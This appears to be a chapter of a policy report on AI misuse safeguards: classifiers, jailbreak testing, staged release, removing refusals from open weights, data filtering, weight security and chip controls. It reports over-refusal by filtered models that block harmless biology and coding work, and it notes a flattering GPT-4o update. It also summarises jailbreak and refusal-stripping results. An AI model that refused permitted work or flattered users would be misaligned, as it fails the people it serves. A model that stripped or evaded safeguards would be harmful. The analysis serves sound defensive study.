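Providers can also pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two forms of the same model, Fable for the public and Mythos for a small group of defenders. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it, so an honest programmer whose request is flagged gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. The weaker model needs its own safeguards, however. The developer paddo notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that in Anthropic's attack tests of the next version,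 every successful attack was on the fallback model.

### How well the filters work

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers of early 2025 were the first filters of this kind with detailed published results. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Automated attempts are a weak substitute for inventive people, so Anthropic also offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, and the participants found one universal jailbreak.

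The classifiers made the model 23.7% more expensive to run, and it refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless queries a day would wrongly refuse 38,000 more of them.

Their successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses much less computation because a lightweight screen covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. It also checks each answer together with the preceding conversation, whereas the original output filter checked the answer alone. Anthropic put the added computation at about 1% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic at 0.05%.

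Computer security is harder to filter than weapons because honest programmers spend much of their time on work that would also help an attacker. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough to release a model as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone. To do so, it set the filters cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and said they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

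According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards before that release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company still expected someone to find one eventually, and doubted that any provider could make a model perfectly resistant. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to shut down any that succeeded.

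Researchers at Amazon soon reported a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that it said blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic already knew about that technique, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Poireault also reports that, according to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". That praise is hard to assess without the test design or a success rate.

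AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Its testers took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Good filters evidently make an attack take more time and effort, enough to stop an impatient amateur but perhaps not a skilled and persistent group. Someone who finds a jailbreak can also share it. Unlike leaked weights, a shared jailbreak stops working once the provider learns of it and corrects the hosted model.

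By September 2026 the filters raised fewer false alarms than they had when Fable 5 launched, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at computer attacks. The company said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even a filter that is almost always right will flag mostly innocent people if attackers are rare enough. Let π be the share of users who are attackers, *s* the share of attackers whom the filter flags, and *f* the share of innocent users whom it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is then

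π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 million monthly users and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. Suppose also that a filter would flag 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 99 |
| Innocent users | 99,999,900 | about 100,000 |

Only about one flagged user in a thousand is an attacker. For even half of flagged users to be attackers, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent user in a million.

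A second check makes the problem more manageable. Suppose a slower, more careful classifier rechecks everyone the filter flagged and picks out 95% of the attackers and 1% of the innocent. That leaves about 94 attackers among roughly 1,100 people. At half an hour each, human investigators would need about 550 hours, which a small team could manage in a month. Eleven in twelve of the suspects would still be innocent, and six attackers would have escaped. These figures depend on the two classifiers making unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same odd but harmless requests, many more innocent people will reach the investigators.

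The provider's response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is. Sending 100,000 innocent people to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but banning them would be a serious injustice, and reporting them all to the police would make the 99 reports that mattered hard to find. This is a good reason for the allow, monitor and block categories, and for Anthropic's choice to reroute flagged requests. Fable 5's alarms, which went off in up to one session in twenty, must have come overwhelmingly from people who weren't planning an attack.

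### Staged release

A provider can start with a few users it trusts and widen access in stages, instead of letting everybody in and relying on filters to separate good uses from bad ones.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model would go to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It reasoned that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models, so the people who maintain the most widely used software should have a chance to find its flaws first. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each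 had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the US government cited national security and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak, but complained that the government's letter gave no details and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It argued that no leading developer could release anything if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

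That argument is convincing for narrow jailbreaks, since AISI's results suggest that no provider could prevent every one. But it doesn't settle who should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government acted without publishing its evidence. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Access returned on 1 July with the new classifier in place, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised designated government partners earlier access to future models.

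| Restriction | Who could use the model | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected defenders only | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic | Nine weeks, until Fable 5 gave the public a model of the same class |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody at first, then selected US organisations | US government | 19 days |
| Mythos models, with fewer safeguards than Fable | Vetted organisations | Anthropic, with US government approval needed in June | Since April, and still in force in November |
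| Pause on general release of new frontier models | The public keeps the older models | Anthropic | No end date as of 30 November |

Vetted access has meanwhile expanded. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply for them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, invites biomedical researchers to apply too. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access to Mythos 5.2 for verified government security teams.

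OpenAI offered access more widely from the start than Glasswing, which at first relied on choosing a few well-known institutions. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets individuals apply by proving who they are and companies apply for whole teams. In April OpenAI said it was extending the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, with a version of its model that refuses less security work. OpenAI's approach reaches small security firms and independent researchers much sooner, but it depends more heavily on identity checks and monitoring.

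The more organisations a provider admits, the more likely one of them is to lose a password or employ someone who abuses their access. If the chance of serious abuse is one in 10,000 per organisation per year, at least one case in a year has about a 2% chance among 200 organisations and is practically certain among 200,000. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. At that scale, vetting can make abuse rarer and easier to trace, but it can't keep every attacker out.

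### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and stopped releasing new frontier models to the public. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and has already delayed some launches.

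Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to secure the weights and work on alignment. The release pause instead depends on a standard that the company sets and judges for itself. Johnson reports that Amodei would like new legislation to let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted, which would take at least part of that judgement away from the company.

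The release pause is the clearest example so far of a developer treating weak filters as a reason not to sell a product. It prevents public misuse of the new models more surely than any classifier could, because the public has no access to them and so can't jailbreak them. But it doesn't affect models already on sale or oblige competitors to wait. Anthropic's rivals could use the time to catch up, or to sell something more capable to the customers Anthropic has turned away.

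Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence about commercial pressure, particularly when nobody knows how long the pause will last. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to work such as security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. That is a considerable commercial sacrifice in an industry where a lead lasts a few months.

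### Where access controls fall short

An attacker can divide a dangerous project into questions that are each harmless. Account monitoring is the main defence because it can reveal the project behind the questions, but only if they all came through accounts the provider can connect. If the attacker spreads the questions over several companies, each company sees only a part of the project that looks like homework. The companies could share information about suspicious users, but they would then need to share records about a great many innocent customers, for the reasons in the base-rate example.

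Tightening the filters to catch more fragments also shuts out more legitimate researchers, and in biology this effect can be large. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If most of those blocks had been mistakes, many students and scientists had needlessly lost access to the best public model. The filters continued to block virology and toxicology, which people use to develop vaccines and test medicines. A virologist at a large institute can apply for verified access, but one at a small laboratory abroad, with no compliance department and a deadline next week, is more likely to give up or download another model.

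The restrictions also hinder people who work on neither subject. On Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. paddo attributes the gap to security filters that interrupted tasks with no security content. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points between the next pair of models on a test of scientific work, 74.6% against 75.3%. This shows that the loss in performance can be small, but because the tests differ, it doesn't prove that the filters became more precise.

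Customers complain about these losses and can take their business elsewhere. They also dislike monitoring. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its Mythos models and admits that the same rule for Fable causes real problems with customers. It is developing a system that would run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, some verified security customers who already had zero-data-retention agreements can keep those agreements while using Mythos 5.2. These customers have passed identity checks, but they are using the model with the fewest safeguards, and Anthropic has the least ability to review what they did with it. A company less worried about misuse would presumably make such exceptions more freely.

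Even if some providers are strict, others will have weaker rules. An attacker needs only one service that offers a capable enough model and doesn't check who is using it or why, so the strictest company's rules protect the public only from misuse that its competitors' models can't yet support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread because employees, customers and journalists reward them, and that other companies then copy what attracts talent. This may work among large companies that compete for the same engineers, but it has much less effect on a small hosting business that rents out somebody else's open-weight model.

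### What is left once a similar model is available to download

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched even the stronger Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks after only five months. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they download, and no provider monitors how they use it.

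The spread of open-weight models changes what counts as a serious failure of a hosted one. After the June suspension, Anthropic and its partners drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover the method. According to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or substantially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. This is sensible, because blocking what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But a jailbreak rated severe in April might be trivial by November with no change to the filter, so falling severity ratings are not evidence that filters are improving.

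In the invented hazard figures used earlier, general access to a dangerous capability raised the risk of catastrophe from 0.5% to 5% a year. If filters and vetting keep the risk at 0.5% a year for five months, until an equivalent open-weight model appears, they prevent about 1.9 percentage points of risk (5/12 × 4.5). After that, the yearly risk is 5% whether or not the original developer keeps its filters. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, a reduction of 1.9 points would justify many wrongful refusals. It would bring lasting safety only if defenders used the five months to fix the weaknesses the new capability could exploit.

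Access controls keep some value even after that. Many criminals are lazy or unskilled and will use whatever is most convenient, which is usually a hosted model, as it was in both of Anthropic's 2025 cases. The best hosted models also stay a few months ahead, so each generation brings new abilities to protect. The hardest decision comes when an ability is no longer exclusive to hosted models. If a provider keeps blocking it, honest virologists and network engineers are still refused, while a determined attacker uses a downloaded model. A provider that wants to help defenders should then relax that block, starting with verified users, and keep strict filters on whatever open-weight models still can't do.

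## Protecting model weights and limiting what released weights can do

Filters, identity checks and monitoring work only while the provider has the sole copy of the weights. Once a thief or the public has a copy, the only safeguards left are those inside the model. A developer who wants lasting protection has to stop people from stealing the weights or build a model that would be of little use to an attacker who had them.

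### Why trained refusals do not last

Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Kevin Esvelt's group demonstrated this early on in a study that Nielsen cites. For that study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pose as terrorists looking for a historical pandemic virus, one that would probably fail to spread today because most people have some immunity. The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model by Meta. Meta's version almost always refused, while a version that outside developers had retrained to drop its refusals almost always tried to help. The retraining had cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million for the computation used to train the original.

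None of the participants got all the information they needed, though one came close. The study did not measure uplift, because it had no comparison group with only a search engine. Its finding about refusals has held up well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. It concludes that someone with enough data and patience can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make this burdensome.

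A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it retrains the model on ordinary, harmless data, according to evidence cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai. Filters that a developer supplies alongside the weights are weaker still, because users can choose not to run them.

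Researchers have tried to build deeper safeguards through "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model lose a body of knowledge. According to Tse and colleagues, it mostly hides the knowledge, and a small amount of retraining brings it back. The researchers who invent such defences also tend to overrate them, often reporting that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people test them.

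### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A little retraining recovers hidden knowledge because the knowledge is still in the model. A developer could instead keep the model from learning it by removing the relevant documents from the training data before pre-training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. They compiled a list of technical terms from papers on biology that could be misused. A simple program checked every training document against the list, and a small AI classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.4% of the main training documents. Even the version with both checks used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

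The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that came without a list of possible answers. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards only after training. Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. However, a filter this strict also removes many harmless documents, and standard tests might miss the effect of losing them.

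The 10,000 steps of hostile retraining took only about 17 hours on two professional chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do that could afford to continue. They expect good training material to be scarcer. The harmless substitute they used, along with its test questions, came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering raises the price of restoring the knowledge from hundreds of dollars to perhaps tens of thousands, plus the help of an expert. That would stop most lone amateurs, but not a state or a well-funded group.

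The filtered models could also usually answer a question about a biology paper when researchers gave them a summary containing the answer. Adding a second technique, which disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood every test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find the document, the model adds little, since the attacker could just read it. This is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may need an expert's help to understand a document and tell which parts matter.

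The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. A provider could leave the dangerous material out of training, then let verified virologists connect the model to a restricted library that contains it. The public would use the model without the library, and no filter would block the virologists' legitimate requests.

The developers of Evo 2, a biology model that the Arc Institute released openly in 2025, applied the idea to DNA. Evo 2 learned from trillions of letters of genetic code instead of text, and it can predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect these viruses. Later that year, James Black and colleagues reported that additional training had restored some of this ability.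 The exclusion therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out, as with the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What happens with larger and cleverer models

The *Deep Ignorance* models had about one four-hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the result might not hold for models that large. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, without damaging their knowledge of biology. They tried removing whole documents, and also removing only the medical words and phrases, which preserves more of the surrounding text.

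Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained without the medical phrases handled medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. At the rate used earlier, the cost of a given ability halves every 0.58 years. For a developer whose spending stays constant, a factor of 7,000 is therefore 12.8 halvings, or about 7.4 years of progress in the filtered subject, and a factor of 30 is about 2.8 years. That delay would be very useful if it held for the largest models, but nobody has shown that it does, and an attacker who retrains the model can shorten it.

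Retraining a larger model to its full medical ability also took less data relative to its original training data. Filtering still did much better than unlearning. At the largest size, a model trained on text with medical phrases removed took 13 times as much text to retrain as one that had "unlearned" medicine. This agrees with *Deep Ignorance*, and the agreement is useful because inventors often overrate their own defences.

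Filtering has a less encouraging record in commercial models. Casper and colleagues report that it proved ineffective in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers seldom publish how much they removed or how, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's filter was too loose or whether the method works less well at that scale. Casper and colleagues also find that, across experiments, filtering tends to work when it removes an entire field of science but not when it removes a narrow topic. A developer may therefore have to remove a good deal of ordinary biology to get rid of a small dangerous part, which would make the model less useful to honest biologists.

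A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable model might work out what its developer left out of the training data. Models can learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional scraps in its English training documents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. That research studied filtering for quality rather than danger, but it suggests that the few documents a filter misses could matter more as models grow. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter correctly passed as harmless.

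Whether a model can work out knowledge that was filtered from its training data depends on the kind of knowledge. A model that understands programming well can find a flaw in a program by reading the code, even if it has never read about hacking. Filtering is therefore unlikely to do much against computer attacks, particularly since defenders need the same skills. But people learned how particular biological viruses behave by experiment. A model can reason from general biology to a list of plausible answers, but somebody has to do laboratory work to find out which is right. For an attacker without a good laboratory, that could turn a question with a ready answer into a research project. So filtering can still help with a model that reasons well, if the missing facts are experimental and the model cannot look them up. Much of the material is in published papers, which limits how often both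 conditions hold.

Some developers hope to separate dangerous abilities instead of deleting them. Tse and colleagues describe experiments in which training confines chosen abilities to one part of the model, so that the developer can withhold that part and publish the rest. These experiments have worked only at small scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be "decoupled from general intelligence".

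### Testing the worst case before publication

Since a developer cannot rely on refusals, it is sensible to test how dangerous a malicious user could make a model before publishing its weights. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Its researchers trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and tasks related to creating threats, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking, using hacking exercises. They compared both copies with existing models and found that both did worse than o3, a model OpenAI hosts itself and rated below its "High" level of danger. OpenAI then published gpt-oss's weights.

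This was a much better test than asking the ordinary model to misbehave and counting the refusals. But the conclusion depended on where OpenAI had set the "High" level, since o3 had already outscored most specialists on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI also had to get the test right the first time. In April 2025, it found that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o too flattering, and it restored the previous version. It could not do this with the larger gpt-oss model, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month.

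Later releases have varied in how much their developers disclosed. The American company Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. The company says it tests models thoroughly and favours releasing them in stages, and it held back the weights of a smaller version until testing was complete. But Willison (2026), a software developer, found Inkling's documentation much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory. Without detailed results, outsiders have little basis for checking a company's tests.

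Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then let customers use it on Z.ai's servers, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. For a model with strong hacking skills, a staged release like this gives defenders a head start, as Glasswing did with Mythos Preview, but the head start ends when the weights are published, whatever the evaluation results.

Under the guidelines that Z.ai helped to write, a developer sorts each model into one of three zones. Green models can be released in full, yellow ones call for restricted or gradual release, and red ones should be withheld until the developer has reduced the risk. The developer should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it, and set the limits lower than for a hosted model. It must also weigh who might use the model, and where, against how well society could absorb the harm. Tse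 and colleagues treat this as an overall judgement and expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. That is realistic, but it means the most permissive developer determines which models the public can download.

Developers often ask how much a model adds to what people can already get. If they rely on this comparison alone, the danger can grow with each release. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the hazard by only 5% over the last, and developers publish ten a year. Every release looks acceptable, yet after a year the hazard is 63% higher. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the cumulative trend.

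### Keeping unpublished weights from thieves

A model that fails a worst-case test is safe to keep only if nobody can steal it. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
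| 3 | Criminal organisations and disloyal employees |
| 4 | The routine operations of the most capable states' hackers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those same states |

To reach RAND's upper security levels, a company would have to keep the weights on very few, isolated machines, limit how much data could leave them, and make sure no employee could copy the weights alone. RAND judged level 5 unattainable at the time without substantial help from national security agencies. These precautions slow research because the people improving a model need to work with its weights every day.

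Outsiders have little firm evidence of how well the leading developers protected their weights in 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard designed mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, which is closest to RAND's level 3. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model, partly to secure the weights, so it evidently considered its existing security inadequate for that model. Both facts come from the company rather than an outside inspection. The lack of confirmed thefts up to the end of 2025 is weak evidence of good security, since a government that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep it secret. Developers can't publish full details of their defences without helping thieves, but an independent inspector could publish just the security level each had reached.

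Each level also requires stronger defences over time, because RAND defined the levels by the people and money that different attackers could bring, and AI is making skilled attacks cheaper. If a criminal group can rent the equivalent of a hundred capable hackers, a company with unchanged defences falls to a lower level.

Protecting a model's weights matters most when nobody else is about to publish an equivalent model, so a single theft would undo more when other restrictions are working well.

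### The case for publishing weights

Publishing weights helps attackers, but it also has benefits, including some for safety, so the policy is not easy to choose.

Much of what outsiders know about safeguards comes from models whose weights they could examine. Research into how a model produces its answers often requires access to its internal calculations, but a hosted model returns only the answers. According to Casper and colleagues, publishing DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could try to break them. Released weights also let auditors check a developer's claims without its permission, and let defenders search their own software for flaws without the risk that a provider will cut off access partway through.

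The commercial argument for open weights is that without them, a few companies would control a technology everyone needs. An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) presents open weights as a way to widen access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. An article from Brookings calls policies that impede open-weight development the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI. Companies that gain from cheap models have an interest in open weights, but so do their customers, who would pay more if there were only two or three providers.

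Governments also want AI that another country can't switch off. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* cites an index of 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them aim to produce language models, and of the 40 that disclose their approach, 23 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model. The think tank CNAS (2026) observed in February that many countries were hedging against possible US restrictions on access to AI. Four months later, the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off every foreign user without notice, but it would not have interrupted a country's use of a downloaded model.

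Open weights give less independence than this suggests. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares free Chinese models to the earlier expansion of the telecommunications company Huawei, arguing that the supplier gives away the weights but profits from the services around them, on which users come to depend. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Still, a government that has downloaded a model can keep using that version if it loses its supplier, which it could not do with a hosted model.

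If American developers stopped publishing weights, much of the world would probably use Chinese ones instead. An article in Just Security makes this argument, and so does *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), which calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Such models would help ordinary users and the companies that build on them, but would do much less to stop terrorists, who can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protection. A safe American model prevents an attack only if it leads developers of less safe models to make them safer or stop publishing them.

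Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing a model as soon as it is ready, or on including detailed knowledge of pandemic viruses. Researchers can do much of their work with supervised access, and businesses can usually wait a few months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects the simple choice between open and closed models on similar grounds. National independence is the hardest benefit to keep this way, since a government that needs a foreign company's approval to use a model still depends on that company.

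### What the law can do, before and after publication

A government has the most influence over a model while a single company holds its weights. The American export control order of June 2026 worked because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, a similar order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but everyone who already had a copy could have kept using it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

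Requiring a licence before a developer publishes weights would catch a dangerous model before its release. It would also largely end open release, since the developer would need to know who was downloading the model. Another Just Security article argues that such controls would hold back American developers while doing little to reduce foreign risks or misuse at home. This objection is strongest for models that foreign competitors already match. For a model clearly ahead of anything available abroad, even a temporary control would delay the spread of its capabilities.

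Few people defend a complete ban on open weights. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether anyone could implement one, and *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, October 2026) discusses what one would mean for national independence. A ban in one country would bind its developers and law-abiding users, but it would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing weights or a criminal from using a copy.

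Governments can instead leave publication legal and impose duties on whoever publishes. A 2026 article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. European rules partly do this. Tse and colleagues report that under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable open models must evaluate and adversarially test them, secure them and report serious incidents. Anyone who substantially changes such a model can become its legal provider and take on these duties. This should improve how companies behave, but a terrorist who retrains a model in private will not comply. In China, a national standards committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks, but this will have little effect on anyone who ignores it.

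Gopal and colleagues proposed instead that developers who publish their weights be liable for any misuse that causes damage above a set threshold. This would give developers a reason to test properly and insurers a reason to inspect the tests. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so bankruptcy limits what a developer stands to lose. Courts would also have to decide how much blame belongs to a developer whose model somebody else altered, a question Tse and colleagues describe as unsettled. Liability would do little to deter a small company with few assets, or one beyond the courts' reach.

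After weights are published, the law can still regulate the businesses that run or distribute them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can check identities and monitor use much as the original developer could. Websites that distribute weights can remove versions that people have retrained for crime, although Tse and colleagues note that conditions of use often disappear when somebody alters a model and uploads it again. Neither measure affects a person who has already downloaded a copy and runs it privately. However, the largest open models need a group of professional machines, which most people would have to rent from a company that could ask how they will be used.

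## Tracking and restricting AI chips

The specialised chips in those professional machines are much easier to track than weights, because each chip is in one place, whereas anyone who has the weights can copy them. The chips also come from very few firms. Nvidia, in the United States, designs more of the leading AI chips than anyone else. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. A government with influence over these firms can count the chips and have some say in who gets them.

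### From the factory to the data centre

A chip passes through several hands before anyone trains or runs a model on it.

| Stage | Who handles the chip | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google and a few others | Set the performance above which a chip needs an export licence |
| Manufacture and packaging | Mainly TSMC and specialist packaging firms | Make the manufacturer check who ordered the chip, and register it |
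| Server assembly | Firms such as Supermicro and Dell | Record which chips went into which server, and who bought it |
| Sale abroad | Exporters and distributors | Grant or refuse a licence |
| Use | Data centres and cloud companies | Inspect the site, verify the chip's location, and ask who is renting it |

United States rules already presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless the designer is approved or the manufacturer can show otherwise. Without that presumption, a front company could order restricted chips straight from the factory. Other checks are only proposals, such as the international registry of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres that Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

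### Export licences and rented chips

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. By late 2026 it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, but not of the newer Blackwell chips. The H200 is still powerful. According to IFP, an American think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation, and developers keep training leading models on older chips for about four years.

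Until recently, a Chinese company could generally rent the chips it was not allowed to buy, as long as they were in another country. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule to close this gap (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling, though it exempts qualifying American-owned buyers there. It also formally removed a control on exporting model weights that the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce.

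The threshold for "a large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 AI chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

A rule like this works only if data centres know who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme, like the one for banks, to learn how Chinese companies use American chips. A cloud company can check a customer's identity and see how many chips they rent and for how long, but it does not necessarily see what they are computing.

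### How many chips smugglers move

The best estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false allegations, failed shipments and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handled. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, but they are not fully independent because they share some cases. The largest uncertainty is the share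 of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at between 10% and 80%.

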